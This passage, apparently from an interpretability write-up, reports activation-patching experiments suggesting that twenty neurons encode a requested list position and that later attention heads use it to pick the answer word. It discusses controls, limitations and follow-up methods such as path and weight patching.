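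The prompt that asks for the second word is the most important control. It alters the neurons' activations about as much as the prompt that asks for the fifth, but it changes the answer to the second word in 68 runs and to the fifth in only 3. The prompt that asks for the third word is a weaker control because it leaves the requested place unchanged and so makes a smaller edit. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, the effect is specific to the requested place, which rules out general damage and a uniform change in confidence as explanations.

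Holding attention at its ordinary weights reduces the number of runs that show the effect from 70 to 8, so most of the effect requires later heads to attend somewhere else. With 100 runs, the difference between 8 and the 2 or 3 in the control rows could be chance. A small part of the effect could also travel through the values that heads copy or through later MLPs.

The results fit the remaining two explanations poorly. A probe identifies "coat" at its own token in 97% of runs when the neurons are set to their averages, compared with 98% of ordinary runs, so the patch has not erased the stored word. On unrelated text, the same patch changes output entropy by only 0.02 on average, as expected if the neurons have no general role in setting confidence.

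Together, these results support a mechanism in which the twenty neurons carry the requested place at the last token, and later attention heads use it to select the word. Position encoding and attention modulation are therefore both correct descriptions.

The results don't identify the heads. Path patching from the neurons to each head's query could identify them and show whether the signal reaches them directly or through other neurons. The results also don't explain why the answer didn't move to the fifth word in 30 runs. Other neurons or heads may carry the original request along with the twenty neurons. These neurons might also help label the listed words, but patching at the last token doesn't test this.

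It is also unclear where the signal comes from. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component can seem critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers. To address this, they copy a component's weights, rather than its activations, from a specially trained model into the same model before that training. If the copied weights restore an internal signal associated with the trained behaviour, the component is a candidate source. For the twenty neurons, a simpler first step would be to patch earlier heads and MLPs and see which ones change the neurons' activations when the request changes from the third word to the fifth. An earlier component may already have turned the word "third" into a position, which the neurons only pass on.
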